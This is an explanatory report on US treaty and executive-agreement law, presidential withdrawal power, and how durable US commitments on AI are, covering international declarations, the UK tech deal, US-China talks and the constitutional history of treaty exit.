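# Presidential Withdrawal Power and the Durability of US Commitments on AI

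## What kinds of international commitment can the United States make?

The United States makes promises to other countries in several legal forms, from treaties that need a two-thirds vote in the Senate to joint statements that need no vote. Presidents have taken the country out of such agreements, often without asking Congress, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether they may. Governments have now begun to make commitments to one another about artificial intelligence (AI), and much stricter ones have been proposed. Whether an American commitment would outlast the president who made it depends a good deal on its form. The form determines who must approve the commitment and whether it binds the country under international law, and it strongly affects who can end it.

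International lawyers use "treaty" for any binding agreement between states, but American lawyers usually keep it for agreements that have gone through the Senate under Article II of the Constitution. Calling the latter "Article II treaties" helps avoid confusion.

### Four legal forms

For an Article II treaty, the president's officials negotiate and sign a text, two thirds of the senators present must consent to it, and the president then ratifies it, although people often say that the Senate does. The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, which created NATO, is an example. The Senate can attach conditions to its consent. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a survey for Congress's non-partisan research staff, explains that a president who rejects those conditions cannot ratify the treaty.

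Few agreements are now made as Article II treaties. In the first fifty years under the Constitution, the federal government concluded 60 Article II treaties and 27 other agreements. Between 1939 and 1989, by the State Department's count, it concluded 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements, which are binding agreements that a president concludes without the Senate's two-thirds vote. Both sets of figures appear in The ALI Adviser's *Executive Agreements and Nonbinding Instruments in the U.S. Foreign Relations Law Restatement*, which reproduces a 2026 draft by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars.

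A congressional-executive agreement rests on an ordinary act of Congress, which takes simple majorities in both houses and normally the president's signature. The best-known case is the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) with Canada and Mexico, in force from 1994, for which Congress voted on a finished text. Congress can also authorise agreements in advance, as it did in 1792 for mail arrangements with foreign postmasters. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023), most executive agreements are authorised this way. Congressional approval may therefore mean a vote on the actual agreement or a general statute passed years before the agreement was drafted.

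A sole executive agreement rests on no statute or treaty, only on powers that the Constitution gives the president, such as commanding the armed forces and receiving ambassadors. The 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War took this form. Such agreements are a small share of the total (5.5 percent between 1946 and 1972, by one count cited in The ALI Adviser), but presidents still use them for important matters. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) lists a security agreement with Ukraine among those for which the State Department has recently cited the president's constitutional authority alone. The Supreme Court has upheld sole executive agreements that settle claims between countries, but the extent of the president's authority is uncertain. Mulligan thinks it unclear whether a court would give effect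 to an agreement that Congress opposed if the president's own power over the subject were doubtful.

(Some executive agreements rest on an earlier Article II treaty, for instance the detailed arrangements for a military base that a treaty has already authorised. How they end may depend on that treaty.)

Article II treaties and executive agreements are equally binding under international law, provided both sides intended to be bound. A partner country therefore has no stronger legal claim against the United States when the Senate has approved an agreement by a two-thirds vote than when the president made it alone. If Senate approval makes a commitment more durable, it must do so through American law and politics.

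A political commitment differs from all of these because the governments do not intend it to be legally binding. The standard example, also cited in US regulations, is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and most European states set out principles on borders, security and human rights. A more recent example is the memorandum of understanding that the United States and Iran signed in Islamabad on 17 June 2026. Neither house of Congress has to approve a political commitment. For those it has reported to Congress, the State Department has relied on the president's authority to represent the nation in foreign affairs. Since 2023, the law has required the department to send Congress the text of significant political commitments, except those that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies make under their own authorities.

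A document's title does not show whether it is legally binding, and a "memorandum of understanding" may or may not be. State Department lawyers decide using the official test in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), which depends mainly on whether the parties intended to create a legal obligation. Precise, checkable promises are evidence of that intent, and vague promises are evidence against it.

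Presidents have a lot of room in choosing the form of an international commitment. The State Department's *Negotiation and Conclusion* (2006), a chapter of its internal manual, lists eight factors for deciding between an Article II treaty and an executive agreement. They include how far the agreement creates commitments or risks for the nation as a whole, what Congress prefers, how past governments handled similar agreements and how quickly the country needs to conclude this one. No court has specified which subjects must go to the Senate. The Obama administration treated the Paris Agreement on climate change as an executive agreement and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a political commitment, and it did not seek the Senate's consent for either.

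### Signature and ratification

Countries can agree that signing alone will bind them, and some executive agreements work that way. Large multilateral treaties usually take two steps. The first is what Bradley (2011), in *Treaty Signature*, calls a "simple signature", which leaves the country free to stay out. The second, binding step is ratification, when the government formally delivers a document declaring its consent. Two parties exchange these documents, while parties to a multilateral treaty each deposit theirs with a central record-keeper, the depositary.

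A simple signature still obliges a country to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. That duty lasts until the country makes clear that it does not intend to join. A new president can therefore drop an unratified treaty by stating that the United States will not join it, and the rules on withdrawal do not apply.

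The main source of those rules is the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty about treaties that a UN conference adopted in 1969. The United States signed it on 24 April 1970 but, more than fifty years later, has still not ratified it and is not a party. President Nixon's message asking the Senate to consent appears in the U.S. Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1971). American courts and the executive branch still treat much of the convention as a statement of customary international law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them out of a sense of obligation. But one witness at a 2016 Senate hearing, whom Mulligan quotes, said that in the Senate's opinion the convention departs from custom in important respects. The articles on withdrawal are therefore a good guide to what other governments will expect from Washington, but a less certain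 guide to what legally binds it.

### Leaving under international law

On the international side there are two things to check: whether the agreement permits withdrawal, and whether the departing country gave notice properly.

Under Article 54 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a country may ordinarily leave a treaty either in the way the treaty provides or, at any time, with the consent of all the other parties. Most modern agreements contain a withdrawal clause, which sets out when and how a party may leave, so in practice countries nearly always use the first route. The 1992 UN climate convention has a typical clause. A party may give written notice once three years have passed since the convention took effect for it, and its withdrawal takes effect a year after the notice is received (quoted in United Nations, 2026). The Paris Agreement's clause sets the same two periods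 (United Nations, *Paris Agreement*, 2025).

Under Article 56, a country may not withdraw from a treaty that has no withdrawal clause unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Even then, the country must give at least twelve months' notice. Omitting the clause therefore makes a treaty harder to leave lawfully, but it also leaves room for dispute about what the parties intended.

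Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a country leave a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but only under strict conditions. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform their remaining obligations. A country cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach, or use the article to leave a treaty that fixes a boundary. The first condition would be a serious obstacle to leaving an AI agreement this way, because a government that signed expecting rapid progress in AI could hardly claim that such progress was unforeseen, although some particular development might conceivably qualify. The government would also have to give its reasons in writing and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months for objections. A country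 that uses the treaty's own withdrawal clause has to meet only that clause's requirements.

Under Article 60, a party to a two-party treaty may also terminate or suspend it if the other party commits a material breach, such as violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose.

These rules do not apply to political commitments. A government can abandon one immediately without breaking international law, though it risks a reaction from its partners. But a solemn enough statement can occasionally become a legal obligation. *Withdrawal from International Agreements* (Mulligan 2018) cites a 1974 case in which the International Court of Justice held that France's series of public declarations legally bound it to refrain from certain nuclear tests in the South Pacific.

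### Notice periods and depositaries

A notice period is the time between the formal announcement of withdrawal and the day it takes effect. Until that day, the country remains a party and must keep complying with the treaty. Its duty to comply then ends, but rights and obligations that have already arisen under the treaty survive. A government can also revoke its notice at any time before the period ends, so a long notice period gives a successor, or a president who reconsiders, the chance to reverse the decision by letter.

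A treaty's depositary keeps the original text, receives ratifications and withdrawals, checks that they are in proper form and tells the other parties. It may be a state, an international organisation or that organisation's chief officer, very often the UN Secretary-General. It must act impartially, and it does not judge a country's reasons for leaving or rule on disputes about a notice. If it and a government disagree over how it is doing its job, it refers the matter to the other states. Its records matter mostly because a clause often counts the notice period from the day the depositary receives the notice, so a speech or social media post does not start the period.

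In the case of the World Health Organization (WHO), a notice period set by Congress became part of the international terms of US membership. Congress authorised membership by a joint resolution in 1948 and reserved the right to leave on one year's notice. The United States then made its acceptance subject to that resolution. The first Trump administration announced a withdrawal in 2020, with effect a year later, but President Biden cancelled it in January 2021, before it took effect. The second Trump administration gave notice again on 22 January 2025. The next day, the UN Secretary-General told the other members, in the United Nations' *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (2025), that the withdrawal would take effect on 22 January 2026, and cited the joint resolution as the source of that date.

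### Leaving under US law

Which branch of government may decide to leave a treaty is a separate question of American law. The Constitution has a procedure for making treaties but none for ending them. Scholars generally accept that the president delivers the notice of withdrawal, since the president speaks for the country abroad. Whether Congress or the Senate must share in the decision to withdraw has long been disputed and remains unsettled.

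Other governments can mostly ignore that dispute. Under Article 67 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a withdrawal notice signed by a head of state needs no further proof of authority. A narrow rule in the convention may let a country cancel its consent to a treaty it joined in flagrant violation of its own fundamental law, but the convention has no matching rule for withdrawal. A partner that receives a notice in the correct form from the White House therefore has little reason to keep treating the United States as a party because some senators object.

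A withdrawal can take effect internationally even when its legality at home is disputed. This happened in 2020 with the Treaty on Open Skies, which let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. A 2019 statute required the president to tell Congress at least 120 days before notifying the other parties. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026), President Trump notified the parties without waiting. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding on itself, called the statute an unconstitutional intrusion on presidential power. Members of Congress objected, but the United States still left the treaty. Conversely, if Congress and the president together abandoned a treaty that allowed no withdrawal, there would be little basis for a legal objection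 at home, but the other parties could call it a breach.

Executive agreements have caused less friction. There is near consensus that the president, who can make sole executive agreements and political commitments alone, can also end them alone. The record on congressional-executive agreements is more mixed. The Eisenhower administration ended a trade agreement with Ecuador in 1955 without asking Congress. In 1986, Congress overrode President Reagan's veto to order the end of an air services agreement with South Africa, and the administration complied. In 2018, OLC concluded that President Trump could withdraw from NAFTA without Congress because the statute behind it did not restrict withdrawal. Some scholars replied that Congress has authority over foreign trade and must therefore make the decision to leave. A new agreement replaced NAFTA before any court tested either view.

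Even an undisputed withdrawal from an agreement may leave part of American law unchanged. Congress often passes a statute to carry out an agreement, and some of the scholars Mulligan surveys argue that a president can end the agreement but cannot thereby repeal the statute. The State Department manual also calls for authorisation from the Secretary of State, or an officer the Secretary names, before officials terminate an agreement or even discuss doing so with a foreign government. This slows down officials who act on their own initiative, but it gives Congress no vote and is unlikely to delay a president who has decided to withdraw.

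| Form | Who approves entry | Who has in practice decided exit |
|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | Two thirds of the senators present; the president then ratifies | Often Congress and the president together in the 19th century; mostly the president alone during the 20th century and since |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Both houses of Congress by ordinary act, before or after the negotiations, and the president | Often the president alone; sometimes Congress, by statute |
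| Sole executive agreement | The president | The president |
| Political commitment | The president, or officials acting for the president | The president |

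## What has the United States promised other countries about AI, and what would ending it take?

Almost everything the United States has promised other governments about AI is a political commitment. The exception is a Council of Europe treaty, which the United States has signed but not ratified, and which is not yet in force for any country. A government can stop keeping a political commitment without giving notice, so who may give notice of withdrawal matters less here than it does for treaties.

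The United States can let a commitment lapse, so that meetings stop and officials no longer act on it, without anyone ending it. It can suspend the commitment by announcing that cooperation will stop until the partner takes some action. Less openly, it can choose non-performance, acting against the promise while leaving it on paper. Or it can formally withdraw by telling the partner that the commitment is over. Under a binding treaty, non-performance is a breach, but a properly notified withdrawal is not. With a political commitment, the differences are mostly practical, affecting how soon the partner finds out and how easily a later official can start again.

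### The Council of Europe convention

The United States signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. American officials helped draft the convention because the United States is an observer at the Council.

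Parties to the convention must ensure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to the Council of Europe, that includes assessing risks repeatedly, telling people when they are dealing with a machine, and giving people seriously affected by an AI system enough information to challenge decisions made with it. For the rest of the private sector, a party may apply the convention's rules directly or take "other measures". The convention doesn't cover national defence or most research and development, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Even if ratified, it would therefore do little to regulate how an American company trains a powerful model or how the Pentagon uses one.

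Several websites have reported the convention's status wrongly. In an August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, an article for an AI auditing firm, Werner (2024) announced that the convention would enter into force on 1 November 2025, after ratifications by countries including the United Kingdom, France, Norway and Moldova. But the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a government record consulted in October 2026, lists 20 countries and the EU as signatories and only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. Britain, Norway and Moldova are listed as having signed but not ratified, and France has no entry of its own. The record gives no date for entry into force. The Council of Europe's own list also shows the EU as the only party.

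According to Werner's original article, the convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. The only ratification so far is the EU's, and the EU is not a member state, so the convention still needs four more, at least three of them from members. It would take effect on the first day of the month after three months had passed from the last required ratification. If the missing ratifications all arrived in mid-December 2026, that would be 1 April 2027.

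A party can withdraw from the convention on roughly three months' notice to the organisation's Secretary General, but this rule does not apply to the United States, which has only signed. The United States could end its limited duty as a signatory by sending a letter saying that it does not intend to join. President George W. Bush's administration sent such a letter to the UN Secretary-General in 2002 about the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. The second Trump administration has not ratified the AI convention, and the Dutch record lists no US renunciation of it. A government may never bother to renounce an unratified signature, because it imposes so few obligations.

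### Statements from the Biden years

President Biden's administration joined several statements on AI that needed no vote in Congress. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, from the first AI safety summit, and the Seoul Declaration of May 2024, governments promised in general terms to cooperate on the risks of advanced AI. The Trump administration did not withdraw from either, but it declined to sign the closing statement at the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Other governments could probably conclude from this that the earlier promises no longer guided American policy. This is about as close as these commitments come to simply lapsing, without a formal withdrawal.

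The State Department presented the first version of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in The Hague in February 2023 and a revised version that November. More than fifty governments, not including China, have endorsed it. They agree, among other things, that senior officials should oversee high-consequence military uses of AI, that personnel should be trained to understand a system's limits, and that armed forces should be able to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is expressly not legally binding and has no withdrawal clause.

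The February version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the November version left that out. A year later, on 16 November 2024, Biden met President Xi Jinping in Lima, and the two affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments put this in their written accounts of the meeting, but the leaders signed no joint document and set up no means of checking compliance.

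The Lima statement mostly repeated existing US policy. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Very little would change if a president dropped the promise to China but kept the policy. Changing the policy without withdrawing the promise would be more serious, and Beijing might not find out for some time.

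### The 2026 talks with China

The Biden administration also had an official channel with China on AI. Delegations met only once before Biden left office, in Geneva in May 2024, but nobody ended that channel either.

Its successor grew out of Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, when he and Xi agreed to start talks on AI between their governments. By July, officials were planning a September meeting. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described it as the first US-China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration. Before Xi's return visit to Washington that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

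The summit produced two commitments on AI, which the White House recorded in a fact sheet released on 26 September, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The two countries set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November 2026, and agreed on a communication channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and according to the fact sheet, both leaders agreed to use it. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. Each government can therefore decide that a particular event did not oblige it to call.

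A White House fact sheet gives only the American account. After the May summit, the American version said Xi had agreed to positions on Iran and North Korea that Chinese statements did not affirm, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. The September commitments on AI are better documented because China's Foreign Ministry issued its own statement. That one-page statement, summarised in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), covered both the incident channel and the November dialogue. The ministry added that the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. If the Pentagon signs that memorandum under its own authority, it will fall under the exception for Defense Department commitments in the law on reporting to Congress, and legislators might not receive the text.

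Neither government has described the dialogue or the channel as legally binding, and neither has announced exit terms. Political support for them is not firm. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, welcomed the dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". On 2 October, a week after the summit, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had turned down appeals for closer cooperation. His refusal did not end the channel, since neither statement had promised close cooperation, but it shows how modest the September commitments were.

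Analysts have disagreed about the value of the talks. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), thought that competition would make it very difficult for the two countries to "take aggressive action together". Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability between the two countries more durable. Wang may have a point, since officials who meet regularly and can phone each other can keep a channel open when relations worsen. But a president can stop such meetings with one instruction, and the Geneva talks ended without any such instruction.

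### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November 2026, around a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

It is hard to tell exactly what Trump and Xi agreed to. In the interview quoted in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026), Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first promise would cover a drone choosing its route or a program sorting radar returns, while the second might cover only large strikes. A written text would at least give lawyers a basis for arguing about which one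 the leaders meant.

The reports trace the understanding to Bessent's interview, not to a document, so the specific promise about military decisions rests on one American official's account. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted a week later that neither side had explained how it would work. At the September summit in Washington, two months before Shenzhen, Xi had said that the development of AI should be "always under human control", according to ABC News, but he was speaking about AI in general.

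The Lima statement of 2024 was narrower, but both governments wrote it down. A later US administration could disown the Shenzhen understanding without withdrawing from it, by saying that Bessent had overstated what the leaders agreed. Without a written text, that claim would be hard to disprove.

### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The Trump administration has put more effort into agreements with friendly countries about AI supply chains. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a grouping that covers chips, minerals, energy and computing. By the second summit, in June 2026, the grouping had 24 member countries plus the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. At that summit, 35 economies also signed a joint statement on AI. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the statement as a commitment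 to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Bean reports that critics have faulted the initiative as non-binding and unfocused, but he still thinks it is the best-placed grouping of its kind.

In mid-November 2026, just before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States and some of these partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Ten is a better count of the signatory governments than the nine given in many reports, including EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which took its figure from the Financial Times. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) includes a State Department photograph whose caption names officials from the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United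 Kingdom. The lists of nine leave out Singapore.

The signatories agreed to identify technologies and infrastructure that AI depends on, share information about weak points in supply chains, and protect technology that could give other states a military or intelligence advantage if they obtained it illicitly. These details come from InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Financial Times story. It also reports that Jacob Helberg, a US official, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign within a week. The declaration provides for five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

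The San Francisco Declaration is almost certainly a political commitment. The Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes a "shared understanding", a phrase governments don't usually use for obligations, and nobody has reported a ratification step or a withdrawal clause. Even Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a hostile article in a Chinese state newspaper, treats it as a political pact. It would most likely end when its working groups stop meeting. If the groups succeed, though, some of their results may be harder to undo, such as export rules in each country's own law and factories that companies have already built.

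### The Technology Prosperity Deal with Britain

The best evidence of how an American AI commitment breaks down comes from a deal with a close ally, the United Kingdom. The two countries signed a memorandum at Chequers, the prime minister's country house, on 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit. The White House published the full text as *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*.

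It covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. On AI, the two governments intended to run joint research programmes, share computing power with researchers and promote exports of chips, data centres and models. They also intended to advance the partnership between their official testing bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute, which would work on methods for measuring AI models, learn more about what the most advanced models can do, and exchange staff.

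The drafting follows the usual pattern for a political commitment. The governments are "Participants" rather than parties, and they "intend" to do things rather than agree to do them. One sentence rules out legally binding obligations, and another rules out commitments to spend money. Under the official US test of intent, this wording means the document is not legally binding.

Even so, the memorandum has something close to a withdrawal clause. Either government may discontinue it by written notice, and the two then choose an end date. If they cannot agree, it ends 180 days after the notice is delivered. This notice period is longer than the one in the Council of Europe convention, but the two governments are only expected to observe it.

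Under the clause that came to matter, the memorandum "becomes operative" alongside "substantive progress" in carrying out the Economic Prosperity Deal, a wider trade arrangement the two countries had reached in May 2025. The negotiators did not define progress or name anyone to judge it, so either side could, in effect, hold up the technology deal if it was dissatisfied with the trade talks.

The United States did so within three months. In December 2025 the New York Times reported that Washington had paused work on the deal because of British digital regulation and food safety rules. Kratsios confirmed the pause on X, writing that the United States hoped to resume once Britain had made "substantial progress" on its trade commitments. "Substantial" is a slightly higher standard than the memorandum's "substantive", though Kratsios may not have intended the difference. TechInformed compared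 his statement with the memorandum and attributed the pause to the clause on when the deal becomes operative.

The American complaints went beyond technology. They concerned Britain's Digital Services Tax (a 2 percent levy on the British revenues of large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces), its Online Safety Act and its food standards. The complaint about food was a little awkward for the United States, because the two governments had affirmed in May that imported food must meet the importing country's standards. Other parts of the trade relationship continued as before, and the two countries had announced an agreement in principle on medicine prices on 1 December.

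Nobody has reported that the United States gave notice of discontinuation, and it had no need to if the memorandum had never become operative. In that case there was nothing to discontinue, and neither the 180 days nor the six months that the governments had given themselves to convene a ministerial working group ever started to run. Both sides treated the episode as a suspension. The British government did not publicly claim a breach, and a spokesperson quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* said that London looked forward to resuming work as quickly as possible.

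The revival has been slow. Talks restarted in February 2026 but remained stuck on the tax and online safety, according to *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026). Washington renewed its pressure by threatening 100 percent tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes. In August the new British government under Andy Burnham was reportedly willing to discuss the tax and perhaps replace it once an international scheme was in place. In late October Kirkwood still called the revival partial and the deal's future uncertain.

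A suspension can do lasting damage even when both governments want to resume, because companies that cancel projects in the meantime may not revive them. American companies had announced £31 billion of investment in Britain alongside the deal, mostly for AI infrastructure, and Kirkwood reports that some of those pledges have since fallen through. Trade friction may not be the cause, since many Britons also oppose new data centres.

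The United States signed similar technology memoranda with Japan and South Korea in October 2025, and more recently with Sweden. Remarks from the Swedish signing appear on a web page titled *Pax Silica*. The British deal is a warning to all three countries that a promise that depends on progress in another negotiation can fail if that negotiation stalls.

### British testing of unreleased American models

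The British AI Security Institute tests the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities and possible misuse. Its testing is most useful before a model's release, and the leading American developers have voluntarily given it pre-release access.

On 11 October 2026 the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute before release, but had now reversed that decision. The evidence is thin because it comes from one newspaper, and representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters followed up (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026).

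If the report is right, the request is the clearest case of non-performance among these commitments. The 2025 memorandum promised a partnership between the two testing bodies and a better understanding of the most advanced models, and the request worked directly against that aim, although the memorandum did not promise Britain access to any company's models. An April 2024 memorandum between the two bodies also had joint testing as its purpose. The American government could answer, however, that the 2025 memorandum was not operative at the time and that neither document was binding.

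The method matters as much as the legal position. The administration reportedly made its request to companies, without invoking any clause, notifying London or issuing a public order. Because American firms hold the models, such a request can cut off a foreign government's access while leaving every international document unchanged. A partner that watched only for formal notices would have missed it. The administration dropped the request just as easily, two days after Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents. Reuters took the two steps as signs of a softer line on AI safety. A later administration could renew the request just as quickly.

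### Does ending any of these need a disputed power?

The constitutional dispute about withdrawal can arise only over a binding agreement in force for the United States, and there is currently none on AI. A president could end every commitment described here by declining to ratify, cancelling meetings and issuing statements about foreign policy, all powers that hardly anyone contests.

The claim might still fail if, for example, a political promise had become a legal duty, as France's declarations on nuclear testing did in the 1974 case. This looks unlikely, because the British memorandum expressly rules it out and the understandings with China are too vague, or too poorly recorded, to show that either side meant to be bound. Even if it had, the dispute would be about international law and would not limit the president's power at home.

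Congress could also have put part of a commitment into American law. If it funded a joint research programme with Britain, a president who refused to spend the money might face a lawsuit under the budget laws. But the lawsuit would concern only the spending, and the president could still end the memorandum.

The Council of Europe convention is the only commitment here that could raise the constitutional question, and only if the United States ratified it and it came into force. A president who wanted to leave would then have to give notice and wait about three months. If the Senate had consented to ratification, critics could argue that the president also needed the Senate's agreement to leave. The same would be true of the much stricter AI treaties some people now propose.

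So the claim holds for everything the United States has promised so far. The country also appears to have made little use of even the undisputed formal powers, and there is no report that it has formally withdrawn from any of these commitments. When it wanted to stop cooperating with Britain, it used a condition in the memorandum and reportedly spoke with some companies.

| Commitment | Legal form | Exit terms | Position in early December 2026 | What ending it would take |
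|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley and Seoul declarations (November 2023, May 2024) | Political commitments | None | Probably lapsed for the United States, which declined to sign the Paris summit statement in 2025 | Nothing further |
| Declaration on military AI (2023) | Political commitment | None | No reported withdrawal | A statement, or a quiet change in military policy |
| Council of Europe AI convention (signed 5 September 2024) | Unratified treaty, not in force | About three months' notice, for parties only | Signature stands; EU the only party | A letter saying that the United States will not join |
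| Biden-Xi statement on nuclear weapons (16 November 2024) | Political commitment, in both sides' written accounts | None | No reported withdrawal | A statement, or a change in nuclear policy |
| Technology Prosperity Deal with Britain (18 September 2025) | Political commitment | Written notice; 180 days if the two sides agree no other date | Suspended in December 2025; talks restarted in February 2026; revival partial in October | Written notice, or simply continued suspension |
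| British testing of unreleased US models | Voluntary company practice, supported by non-binding memoranda | None for the companies | Reportedly restored in October 2026 after a US request to stop | A request to the companies |
| Pax Silica AI statement (June 2026) | Political commitment | None reported | In place | A statement, or a change of policy |
| US-China AI dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | Political commitments, in separate written statements | None announced | In place; next exchange was due by November | Cancelling meetings or leaving calls unanswered |
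| San Francisco Declaration (November 2026) | Almost certainly a political commitment | None reported | Ten signatories, with more expected | Leaving the working groups |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI (November 2026) | Oral, on one US official's account | None reported | No written text reported | A denial, or nothing |

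## Does the Constitution let a president leave a treaty without Congress?

A president acting alone can probably take the United States out of an Article II treaty if Congress has said nothing on the matter and the treaty or international law permits withdrawal. Most scholars of foreign relations law think so, and presidents have regularly acted on that view since the 1930s. But the Constitution contains no rule about leaving treaties, so the case for this power rests heavily on presidents' past practice and how rarely Congress has objected.

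### What the text leaves open

Curtis Bradley, a University of Chicago law professor who has written much of the modern scholarship on the question, thinks the framers may not have considered how treaties would end. He told Goldsmith in *Can Trump Pull Out of NATO?* that the country had only seven treaties at the time and no plans to leave any of them.

The Constitution doesn't say how to end a treaty, so lawyers have argued by analogy. The two obvious analogies, repealing a statute and firing a senior official whom the Senate has confirmed, lead to opposite answers. The Constitution has no procedure for repealing a statute, yet everyone agrees that repeal takes the same steps as enactment. It also has no procedure for firing those officials, apart from impeachment, but presidents can generally fire them alone.

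Alexander Hamilton and James Madison debated a similar question in 1793, after President Washington declared the country neutral in France's war with Britain. Hamilton wrote that the president alone could suspend a treaty, even though making one also required the Senate. Madison replied that a president had no more right to suspend a treaty than to suspend any other law. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel quoted both men in *Authority to Withdraw from the North American Free Trade Agreement* (2018) and conceded that the founders had left no clear answer.

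### How practice changed

In 1798, with war against France looming, Congress passed and President Adams signed an act declaring that four treaties with France no longer bound the United States. It is the only time Congress has tried to end a treaty directly, without relying on the president to send notice. Thomas Jefferson wrote in the *Manual of Parliamentary Practice* (1801) that only an act of the legislature can rescind a treaty, because treaties, like statutes, are supreme law.

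Later commentators have been more cautious about the 1798 act, since Congress passed it alongside measures authorising limited hostilities against France. It may show only that Congress can end treaties when it goes to war. Hessel argued more broadly, in a 2016 note in the *Yale Law Journal*, that Congress should have a part in withdrawal because founding-era lawyers regarded withdrawal from a treaty as a justification for war, and Congress has the power to declare war. This argument applies less well to a modern treaty whose members have agreed in advance that any of them may leave.

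For most of the next hundred years, presidents involved legislators in one way or another, although nobody settled whether that meant the Senate or the whole Congress. In 1846 President Polk asked Congress for authority to end a treaty with Britain over the Oregon Territory, and Congress gave it. President Pierce ended a navigation treaty with Denmark in 1855 on the authority of the Senate alone. President Lincoln acted first and got approval later. After Confederate raids from Canada in 1864, Lincoln gave Britain notice that the United States would leave an agreement on the Great Lakes. Some senators argued that the notice had no effect until Congress confirmed it, which Congress did in February 1865. (The government then revoked the notice before the six months were up.)

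President McKinley's notice to Switzerland in 1899 may have been the first treaty exit by a president acting entirely alone, according to Bradley (2018), in *Exiting Congressional-Executive Agreements*. McKinley ended only certain clauses of a commercial treaty, and because those clauses conflicted with a federal statute, he could claim to be following Congress. Ten years later, an executive branch memorandum cited by the Congressional Research Service still called joint action with Congress the more "effective and unquestionable" method. In 1911 President Taft gave Russia notice and then asked the Senate for approval, which both houses granted.

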